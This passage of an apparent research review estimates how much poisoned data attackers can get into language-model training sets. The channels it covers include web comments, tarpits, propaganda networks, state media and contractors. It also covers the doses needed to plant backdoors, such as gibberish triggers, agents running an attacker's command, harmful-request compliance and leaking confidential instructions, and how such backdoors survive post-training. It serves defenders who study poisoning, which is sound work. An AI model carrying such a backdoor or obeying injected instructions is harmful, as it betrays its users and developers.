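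In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 let visitors post without an account. An attacker who won't create accounts and picks pages at random would therefore need about 820,000 of them. Picking only pages that don't require an account would bring the number back to about 6,300, if those pages survive curation as often as the others.

The filters judge whole documents, so whether a poisoned comment survives seems to depend mostly on the quality of the page around it. Pages with their natural comments survived filtering 7.2 percent of the time, not much more than the 5.5 percent for pages with poisoned comments. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but survival did not improve significantly.

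HalfLife's main estimate leaves out a step that some developers add, in which a language model rewrites web pages into cleaner prose. In tests of this step, a planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of documents, but a backdoor's trigger survived in only 6.7 percent. If a developer rewrites web text, an attacker may therefore be able to insert much less backdoor data than 0.13 percent implies, though manipulating the model's beliefs remains feasible.

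### How far to trust the comment estimate

Graf and colleagues did not post on any live website, because doing so could have harmed users. They tested their own installations of WordPress, the software behind 85 percent of the pages with comments, and confirmed that default settings accepted anonymous comments and that crawlers could read them. Real sites often run spam filters, limit how fast visitors can post, or hold comments for a moderator. Nobody has measured how many of the 6,300 comments would get past those defenses, so 6,300 is a minimum number of attempts under this pipeline.

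The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after the attacker posts there. The large AI companies run their own crawlers, which may visit different pages.

The 5.5 percent survival rate comes from a single curation pipeline, and the rate varies a lot between pipelines. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the pipelines behind three other public text datasets and ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl responses through each. C4's pipeline kept 15.3 percent, FineWeb's kept 8.7 percent, and DCLM's kept 0.2 percent.

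Replacing the 5.5 percent with those rates gives about 2,300 to 174,000 comment pages for 250 included documents. The substitution is crude because Zhang and colleagues sampled every sort of page, in every language. The upper figure is especially uncertain because 0.2 percent of their sample is only about four pages. Still, a defender who applies the 0.13 percent to a different pipeline could err on the side of caution by a factor of ten or more. Inserting marked text into stored pages and running them through the defender's own pipeline would give a better estimate.

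The two studies also count different things. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that were far longer than a 37.5-word comment and written entirely by the attacker, whereas a comment is only part of somebody else's page. Adding 250 comments to a training set may therefore not have the same effect as adding 250 complete documents.

Attackers do not seem to use this channel much yet. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, for text that tells an AI system to ignore its instructions. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages. Site operators had placed 80.6 percent of the cases, often to fend off crawlers. Ordinary users had placed only 220, on 127 pages, for example in comments. If 3.4 percent of the searched pages had comments, that is 127 pages compared with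 roughly 40 million that had comments.

This text was meant for AI systems that read a page live, not for training. A keyword search also cannot find a planted opinion that looks like any other comment, so the count shows only that people rarely use comments for one recognizable kind of attack on AI systems.

### Why advertisements do not get in

Graf and colleagues applied HalfLife to ads placed by automated exchanges and found that an attacker can get essentially no poison into the training data through them, although buying an ad looks like an even easier way to put text on thousands of pages. They examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text ads. Nearly 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders, because the ads load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them.

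Running scripts makes little difference to how much advertiser text a crawler collects. On 10,000 pages that Graf and colleagues loaded in full, about three quarters of the ad slots held frames whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6 percent contained readable text, but all of it was Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, not text from an advertiser. These results don't cover sponsored articles, which a publisher approves and prints as ordinary text.

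### What poisoning tools have placed so far

Some website owners and activists already try to spoil AI training data. Poison Fountain is a service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website operators can redirect AI crawlers to it. Tarpits, such as Nepenthes, trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They mainly waste a crawler's time, but their nonsense can still end up in a dataset.

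Zhang and colleagues traced the output of such tools from the web into training data. They found eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed were serving generated content, then downloaded every page that Common Crawl had archived from each. In the six releases from January to June 2026, three addresses accounted for 564 distinct documents: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain.

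The tools' developers ran all three addresses themselves. The other five had placed no poison in Common Crawl's archive. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another used scripts to load its text, so Common Crawl stored an empty page. An independent deployment of Poison Fountain did not appear in the archive.

The count of 564 documents is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found another 4,353 on two sites run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine, but excluded them because no Reddit post had disclosed those sites. There could be many more unannounced deployments.

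Pages archived by Common Crawl can still be filtered out before training, so they also searched FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. Of the three disclosed sources, only Nepenthes had been archived early enough to appear in it. The two crawls they searched contained 36 Nepenthes pages, one of which was in FineWeb. Their copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3 percent of archived Nepenthes pages, which predicts about one page in 36. The match is a useful check on their approach, though a single page is very little data.

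Poisoned code might be more likely than poisoned prose to get into training data. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's code through the curation steps of StarCoder2, a family of coding models, and 93.6 percent of it passed, compared with 95.0 percent of real code from GitHub. Between 0.1 and 50.8 percent of Poison Fountain's prose passed curation, depending on the pipeline. Human reviewers found defects in 66.5 percent of the poisoned code samples before curation and in 65.2 percent of those that passed, so the filters did almost nothing to remove the errors.

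The 93.6 percent survival rate applies to code already in public repositories, where StarCoder2's developers got their data. Poison Fountain serves its code from a website, so someone would have to upload it to a repository first. Zhang and colleagues mention a program that automates such uploads but did not measure how much code people have uploaded with it.

These tools have put hundreds or thousands of pages into the archive, and one known page into a finished dataset. None of these pages was part of a coordinated backdoor. Poison Fountain's errors vary from document to document, while the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments all trained the model to give the same response to the same trigger.

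### Propaganda networks and state media

Governments have more resources than activists. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the network's sites from its training data. It reports that the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network apparently aimed to reach AI training data more than human readers.

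*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), measured how much of this material Common Crawl had archived. The network's English-language site had 37 articles in the archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. If these pages survived curation at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for ordinary pages, between 80 and 6,100 would end up in a training set, depending on the pipeline. Nobody has measured the actual rate for the network's pages. A developer who knows the network's domains can block them all, as TildeOpen's developer did.

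DFRLab tested whether archived propaganda had reached the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. The model continued almost verbatim an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

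Llama could not reproduce articles from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab concludes that archiving does not guarantee inclusion in training. That is true, but this test is weak evidence for it. The articles may have been filtered out, but Llama may also have trained on them without memorizing them.

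A third operation, the pro-China network Glassbridge, mostly failed because its pages load their text with scripts, which left that text out of the archived copies DFRLab checked. Paid press releases on the same sites used ordinary text, and Llama could complete some of them. An attacker therefore appears able to get text into training data by paying for a press release, but not by paying for an automated advertisement.

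The best evidence of how much text an attacker can get into training data concerns official state media, because researchers have found it in datasets that had already been curated. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual companion for state-run or state-funded outlets and extracted 118 million articles. In 2025 these outlets supplied only 0.19 percent of the English pages, but 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages and 17.8 percent of the Uyghur ones.

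These shares include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they are not estimates of propaganda. About 58 percent of the Uyghur state-media pages came from outlets under government editorial control. In English, such outlets' share of state media rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the most recent jump to independent publishers blocking crawlers, which leaves controlled outlets with a larger share of what remains. An attacker's share of a dataset can therefore grow even if the attacker writes nothing new.

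Blocking official sites removes only part of this material. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the rest came from elsewhere on the web.

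Commercial models have probably trained on state-coordinated news too. When Waight and colleagues gave several of them the first ten words of phrases typical of this news, the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly.

Whether any of this counts as data poisoning depends on intent. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, since the state was writing for human readers. Intent doesn't change the estimate of how much poison an attacker could insert, because a government that did want to poison a model could use the same outlets and expect millions of documents to get into the training data.

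### Text from live search is not training data

Reports about propaganda in chatbots often confuse text the model was trained on with text it reads while answering. Many chatbots search the web when they answer a question, and the pages they find affect that one answer but leave the model itself unchanged. A developer can block a bad site from search immediately, but may have to retrain the model to remove the influence of text it was trained on.

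The most widely quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. It reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's narratives in 33 percent of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covered the report under a headline about training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about chatbots' "retrieved data."

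A later audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. It asked four chatbots with web search 13 questions based on Kremlin disinformation, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually with some caution. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The audit attributes the citations to searches that turned up little else. It also criticizes NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

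Neither audit shows what was in the training data, because the chatbots could also look things up. The dates also make training an unlikely explanation for NewsGuard's result. DFRLab found only 37 of the English site's articles in Common Crawl in November 2024, four months before NewsGuard published. Companies' private crawlers may have collected more, but models on the market in early 2025 had little time to be trained on those articles.

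Live search is a separate risk from training-data poisoning. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved toward that country's claims. A defender who counted such cases as evidence about the training set would overestimate how much of it an attacker can poison and might spend money on the wrong defense.

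### Contractors, insiders and users

HalfLife doesn't help with post-training data, because most of it doesn't come from web crawls. A contractor who writes examples, an employee who can edit a dataset, and a user whose ratings feed into training each have direct access to part of this data. Carlini and colleagues excluded insiders from their study by assuming that everyone who maintains or distributes a dataset is honest.

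Outside researchers have trouble measuring these channels because the datasets are private, but the developer's records should show how many examples each contractor supplied, who can change a dataset after review, and how many ratings came from each account. Those counts are upper limits on what one person could poison, and the limit for two people working together is the sum of their counts.

The next step is to estimate how many poisoned examples would get past review. Suppose a contractor supplies 1,000 examples and poisons ten of them. A reviewer who reads a random 5 percent, and recognizes every poisoned example on sight, will miss all ten about 60 percent of the time. With 250 poisoned examples, the same check would almost certainly catch at least one. Random checks therefore reduce the number of poisoned examples a contractor can expect to get through, but not to zero. If the poisoned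 examples look correct to a human reader, the checks may not reduce the number at all.

These checks don't limit someone who can edit the data after review. Unless the developer compares the final files with the reviewed ones, it is safest to assume that person can alter every example in the dataset.

Public repositories and user ratings fall in between. Anyone can upload a fine-tuning dataset and poison any share of its examples. If a developer adopts the dataset, all of the poisoned examples enter the training data, and otherwise none do. For ratings, Hillel and colleagues showed that one user's votes can change a model, but one account's influence in a commercial system depends on how the company samples and weights user feedback.

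### The objection that access is assumed

He et al. object that researchers take an attacker's access for granted, based on a survey of attacks on every stage of a language model's lifecycle. Their main example of a developer that guards and cleans its data is Meta, with its Llama series. They add that post-training data comes from people working under the developer's supervision.

For web text, the later measurements answer much of this objection. Secrecy does not keep out an attacker who only publishes pages for a crawler to find. Zhang and colleagues traced a Nepenthes page into FineWeb, and Li and colleagues found millions of state media documents there. Cleaning helps less than He and colleagues suggest, because the filters target badly formed text, not false or malicious text. Llama itself is a counterexample, since it could reproduce the RT article.

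But the strongest evidence concerns governments and large publishers. For an anonymous outsider with a modest budget, the evidence consists of the simulated comments of Graf and colleagues and one page of tarpit nonsense. None of these studies documents an outsider getting hundreds of coordinated documents into a commercial model's training set. The failures of advertisements, Glassbridge and several poisoning tools show that an attack that looks easy in theory can fail completely.

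The objection is stronger for post-training, where developers choose their suppliers and can read much of what they deliver. Supervision makes access harder for outsiders but does little to stop an attacker who is a supervisor or trusted vendor. He et al. do not claim that access is impossible. They call for research on realistic ways to inject data, including through web crawling, and HalfLife is an example of such research.

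A defender can therefore treat access to training data through the web as established and focus on how much access a particular attacker would have. The quality of the evidence on this varies greatly by channel.

| Channel | Attacker | Measured capacity | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains in image datasets | Anyone with about $60 | 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M in 2023 | Good for 2023: Carlini and colleagues priced real domains and logged real downloads. Hashes now protect six datasets. |
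| Timed Wikipedia edits | Anyone who can edit | 6.5% of English edits reach a snapshot | Moderate: an estimate from past edits that ignores bans and rate limits |
| Web comments | Outsider with automated posting | 0.13% of random pages, or about 4% of pages with comments | Moderate: Graf and colleagues used real pages and filters but simulated the posting, with one pipeline |
| Automated advertisements | Anyone who buys ads | None found | Strong: more than a million ad slots |
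| Poison Fountain and tarpits | Activists and website owners | 564 documents archived in six months; one page found in FineWeb | Strong for the pages found, but unannounced sites are missing |
| Poisoned code in public repositories | Anyone who uploads code | 93.6% passes curation; amount uploaded unknown | Good for survival only |
| Pravda network | State-aligned publisher | About 40,000 English pages archived by November 2025 | Good for archiving, weak for training |
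| Official state media | Governments | 0.19% of English pages and 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb's datasets | Strong: direct counts after curation, though they include independent broadcasters |
| Post-training data | Contractors, insiders, users | Up to the number of examples the person supplies or can edit | Depends on the developer's own records |

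## Estimating how much poison does harm

The harmful dose is the number or share of poisoned examples an attacker needs in the training set for an attack to start working. Researchers find it by training models on different amounts of poison and testing each one. Published doses range from 20 fine-tuning examples to about 500,000 pretraining documents, mostly because the attackers in these experiments have different goals and poison different stages of training.

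### Simple backdoors planted in pretraining

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that much text. For each of these eight setups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random and repeated the training with three random seeds.

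The planted behavior was to write gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues detected it by measuring perplexity, which is low for text a language model predicts well and high for nonsense. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

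Halving or doubling the clean text made little difference. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could offset the extra clean text they are trained on. Another likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to contradict the planted rule.

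A second set of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and the backdoor that switches from English to German. The researchers resumed from a checkpoint halfway through training and varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, not on their share.

Poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behavior. An attacker whose pages are scattered across a web crawl would get the more effective, spread-out arrangement without trying.

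The 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's training mix is about 23 times as large, and GPT-6 Astra's training text is at least 38 times as large. If the pattern continues, 250 documents would still be enough, but Souly and colleagues didn't test that. The behaviors they planted were also low-stakes. They chose producing gibberish and switching to German partly because they could measure both during pretraining, and they left open whether more complex behaviors need more poison.

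### A more dangerous behavior needs a larger dose

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, so that a trigger would make them run a command the attacker chose. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned data, then put each through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any model size.

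This isn't a strict replication of the earlier result, because the behavior was different and the low-dose tests came after post-training had begun. The documents also averaged about 200 tokens instead of 1,680, so 250 of them held 50,000 tokens of poison instead of 420,000. A fairer comparison uses 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. At that dose, the largest model ran the command for only 1.4 percent of triggered prompts, even with 32 tries at each. This behavior was therefore harder to plant than the earlier one, even with a similar amount of poisoned text.

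The attack did work when poison made up 0.1 percent of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents. With a trigger that could occur in ordinary work, the largest model ran the command on a single try about 51 percent of the time, and at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 percent of prompts. With a rare string as the trigger, those rates were about 2 percent and 10.5 percent.

Larger models were more vulnerable at that dose. With the ordinary trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 percent for the smallest model to 51.9 percent for the middle one and 92.7 percent for the largest. All three trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models learned more from the same poison.

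The pattern was less clear when larger models also received more clean text. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest. If the harmful dose were nearly constant, these rates should have been similar. But each comes from a single run, and results can vary a lot by chance. At the 0.1 percent dose, three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent. The experiments of Hu and colleagues therefore rule out treating 250 as a universal dose, but they don't settle whether the dose for this behavior is constant.

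A defender can't count on ordinary tests to detect these larger doses. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one.

### Smaller doses in fine-tuning

An attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data usually needs fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. One version, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

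Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the same success rate. The increase would be only three or four, according to a formula the researchers fitted to their results. They caution that slightly different data could produce a different formula, but their tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo support the same conclusion. The language-switching backdoor passed an 80 percent success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

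The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples, the harmful dose for GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value. The learning rate controls how much each update changes the model. An attacker usually doesn't know this setting in advance, and a defender who changes it may change the harmful dose.

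Effective doses were smaller in some other fine-tuning experiments and larger in others. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 poisoned examples were enough for more than 90 percent success in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people train and share separately from the main model. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2 percent) also gave more than 90 percent success.

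In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) report the result for agents that most closely matches the constant-count finding. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to add a harmful action to its normal work when a trigger appeared. They varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181. The backdoor never reached their 90 percent success threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up nearly half the data. It commonly reached the threshold with about 1,000 or more.

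As in the earlier experiments, the number of poisoned examples predicted the attack's success better than their share of the training data did. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the tests by Souly and colleagues, so this is weaker evidence that extra clean data offers no protection.

Too much poison also made the backdoor easier to notice. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2 percent of ordinary prompts. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker who supplies most of a small fine-tuning dataset therefore risks exposing the backdoor, though this risk hardly matters in pretraining.

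Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed finished with almost the same training loss, the measure of error that developers watch. But the backdoor's success rate when the trigger was present ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent across the runs. A defender who trains one test model with a given dose and finds no backdoor has therefore not shown that the dose is safe.

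Model size doesn't predict the outcome reliably either. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked well at most sizes, including the largest, but succeeded only 2 to 15 percent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. That model was among the most vulnerable to a backdoor that disabled refusals. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

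### Whether later training removes a backdoor

He, Xing and colleagues argued that later training stages can dilute poison planted in earlier ones. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports the most direct test of this for pretraining. Models with up to 7 billion parameters were pretrained on 100 billion tokens, then went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, both without poison.

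With 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the gibberish backdoor survived both stages and worked on up to 100 percent of triggered prompts. Poisoning 0.01 percent worked about as well, and 0.001 percent was still clearly effective. That smallest effective amount is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, so the two sets of experiments roughly agree on how much poison it takes to produce this behavior.

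The backdoor that made a model repeat its confidential instructions also survived at 0.1 percent. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of those instructions than clean models did under a handcrafted attack.

The attempt to make models comply with harmful requests failed because the poisoned models couldn't reliably produce the behavior even before safety training. When given the trigger, they often wrote incoherent text, perhaps because they had trained too little to answer such requests at all. The success with about 100 fine-tuning examples in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fits this explanation, since that model could already hold a conversation. The failure in pretraining is therefore weak evidence that a more capable model would be safe, and no evidence for dilution.

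Other experiments do support the dilution argument. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. Continued pretraining on clean text also weakened the language-switching backdoor, though slowly and at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in.

They also simulated safety training by teaching the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. 100 such examples cut the success rate below 30 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero for Pythia. Similarly, in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, DPO on clean data deactivated a backdoor that had made the model comply with harmful requests.

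These last tests favor the defender because the clean examples taught the opposite of the planted behavior. Developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, so they may accidentally remove a backdoor that makes the model comply. They're less likely to have examples that contradict a behavior they haven't thought of.

Agent backdoors have proved more durable. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports an ordinary backdoor that initially worked every time. Clean fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 40 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model and 49 percent in a 3-billion-parameter one. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 44 and 55 percent. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the small increases may be due to chance, but reinforcement learning clearly didn't remove the remaining backdoor.

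In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. With the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's average success rate in the largest model rose from 30.2 percent after pretraining to 92 percent after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning had taught the model the format in which agents receive requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged. A developer who tested the model only before post-training could have underestimated the danger.

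Post-training seems to remove a backdoor most reliably when it contradicts the planted behavior, but few of these experiments tested that explanation directly. Later clean training therefore isn't enough reason to assume that an attacker needs more poison to do harm. A defender would need to test that assumption on the specific behavior and post-training data.

### Changing what a model believes

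The dilution argument is stronger for belief manipulation. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included their poisoned comments about rival companies. They tested each model's preference on 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of companies.

A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's company 52.5 percent of the time. Poisoning 0.1 percent of the tokens raised this to 71.5 percent, an increase of 19 points. A hundredth as much poison, 0.001 percent of the tokens, still raised it by 11.2 points.

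The count of poisoned tokens appears to matter more than their share here too. Graf and colleagues report only shares, but they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can calculate the counts. The 65-million-parameter model with 0.01 percent poison was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model with 0.001 percent poison was trained on about 284,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. Across all sizes, the shift grew with the count and leveled off at around 20 points once the count reached a few million.

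For the largest model, 0.001 percent was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each. At the inclusion rate of about 4 percent for pages with comments, an attacker would have to post on about 260,000 pages. That is far more than 250 documents would require, but an automated campaign might manage it.

Ordinary fine-tuning then removed most of the shift. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the shift fell from 19 points to 2.6. The remaining effect may be partly noise, because a tenth as much poison left a larger shift of 3.3 points. Larger models kept less of the shift. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

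Poisoned comments without question-and-answer labels shifted the largest base model by 18.2 points, almost as much as text formatted like a chatbot conversation. Their effect disappeared after fine-tuning. Such natural-looking text may pass filters more easily, but it did less lasting harm in this experiment.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports contrary results. When 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens were poisoned, models with up to 7 billion parameters still favored the attacker's products and false facts after both fine-tuning and DPO. The two sets of experiments used different models, poison and fine-tuning data, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Dilution can greatly weaken a planted preference, but a developer can't rely on it.

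Both sets of experiments compared the probabilities of prepared statements. A shift of 19 points doesn't mean 19 percent more users will receive the attacker's recommendation, because a model may give a balanced answer or refuse to choose. But even a small shift can matter to an attacker if many people ask about the topic.

### Lowering a model's overall quality

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to poison a larger share of the data. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with different shares of poison. They compared each model's performance on clean text with that of an unpoisoned model that had the same design, amount of training text and training schedule.

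If Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, so that 0.1 means 10 percent, the results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × η^a

Here η is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a wasn't a whole number. It changed during training, and at the end of the planned schedule it was higher in larger models.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks when a developer removes poison. Removing 90 percent of the poison reduces the damage a hundredfold if a is 2, but only tenfold if a is 1.

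A simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. In this theory, the model's error on clean text is shaped like a smooth bowl, with the clean model at the bottom. Poison moves the trained model away from the bottom by a distance proportional to η. Because the bowl is flat at the bottom, the error rises with the square of that distance, and therefore with η².

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ. Its error on clean data is θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and its error on poison is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at 1. If a share η of the training data is poisoned, training minimizes (1 − η)θ²/2 + η(θ − 1)²/2, which gives θ = η. The error on clean data is then η²/2, which is 0.00005 with 1 percent poison and a hundred times smaller with 0.1 percent.

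Halder and colleagues proved that the same quadratic rule holds for smooth error functions with a well-defined minimum. So an exponent that isn't a whole number means that language models violate some assumption of this theory.

Their proposed explanation is that the bowl is almost flat in many directions. Training ends before the model reaches the bottom in those directions, and even a little poison can push it a long way. Longer training brings the model closer to the clean solution but also gives the poison more time to push it away. In their analysis, the balance between these effects can produce an exponent between 1 and 2.

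Halder and colleagues also solved a simpler regression model exactly and found that the exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter. In one case, the damage is proportional to η when data is plentiful but to the square root of η when it is scarce. With scarce data, removing 99 percent of the poison would therefore reduce the damage only tenfold. This is because each feature appears in only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned one can dominate what the model learns about it. They acknowledge that the connection between this regression model and real language models is still a hypothesis.

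These measurements may understate the damage an attacker could do with the same number of tokens by trying to lower the model's general quality. The poisoned texts contained a trigger followed by gibberish or French, so the harm to clean text was a side effect of a backdoor. The experiments also used larger poisoned shares than most backdoor research does, so extending the fitted curve down to a few hundred documents is risky.

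General damage still looks like the wrong goal for an attacker with few resources. Poisoning 0.1 percent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would take about 3.5 million documents of the length used by Souly and colleagues. A government with many news outlets could produce that much text, but a lone commenter almost certainly couldn't. A defender should set the poisoning budget as a share of the data for general damage, but usually as a number of documents for backdoors. The results for base models suggest that a number of documents also suits attacks on a model's beliefs.

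### Harmful doses by goal

| Goal and training stage | Dose | Largest model tested | Survival through later training | Unknown at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger, pretraining | 250 documents work; 100 fail | 13 billion parameters | Survives fine-tuning and DPO at 0.001% of tokens, in models up to 7 billion | Whether 250 documents are enough among trillions of tokens |
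| Leaking confidential instructions, pretraining | 0.1% of tokens works | 7 billion | Survives fine-tuning and DPO | The smallest effective dose |
| Running an attacker's command, pretraining | 0.1% of tokens works; 250 documents fail | 4 billion | Survives fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | Whether larger models need less poison |
| Complying with harmful requests, pretraining | Fails at 0.1% of tokens | 7 billion | Backdoor never worked reliably | Whether a more capable model would learn it |
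| Complying with harmful requests, fine-tuning | About 90 to 100 examples work | 8 billion | Clean DPO deactivated it in one set of experiments | How the dose changes with a full commercial post-training process |
| Harmful agent actions, fine-tuning | Fails below 750 examples; often works from about 1,000 | 4 billion | Other agent backdoors kept 44 to 55% success in models of 3 and 7 billion | Whether the dose depends on model size |
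| Favoring a company or false fact, pretraining | 0.001% of tokens shifts a base model by 11 points | 1.3 billion at that dose; 7 billion at 0.1% | Mostly disappears at 1.3 billion; persists in separate tests up to 7 billion | How much the answers that users receive would change |
| Lower overall quality, pretraining | Damage rises as a power of the poisoned share | 1.3 billion | Not tested | The exponent, and whether the power law holds at very low doses |

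## Deciding when corrupted data may be treated as random noise

The doses in these experiments apply to deliberately designed poison. Most errors in training data are accidental, as when annotators misread items, software garbles text, or automatic graders reject correct answers. If a developer can safely treat a source's errors as random, methods that take little work are enough for that source, and stronger defenses would add work without benefit.

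### Why random errors usually do little harm

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It cites an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, which found that 38.5 percent were correct. Differences in language, formatting or notation caused most of the mistakes. Evidence of deliberate poisoning is much scarcer. Carlini and colleagues looked for real cases of their expired-domain attack and found none.

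Random errors also tend to cancel out. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labeled examples for every clean one. Accuracy stayed above 90 percent. Each of the ten digits receives about ten of the 100 random labels, and the clean example gives the correct digit an eleventh. That lead is small, but it shows up reliably if the dataset is large enough, so tolerating this much noise required more data.

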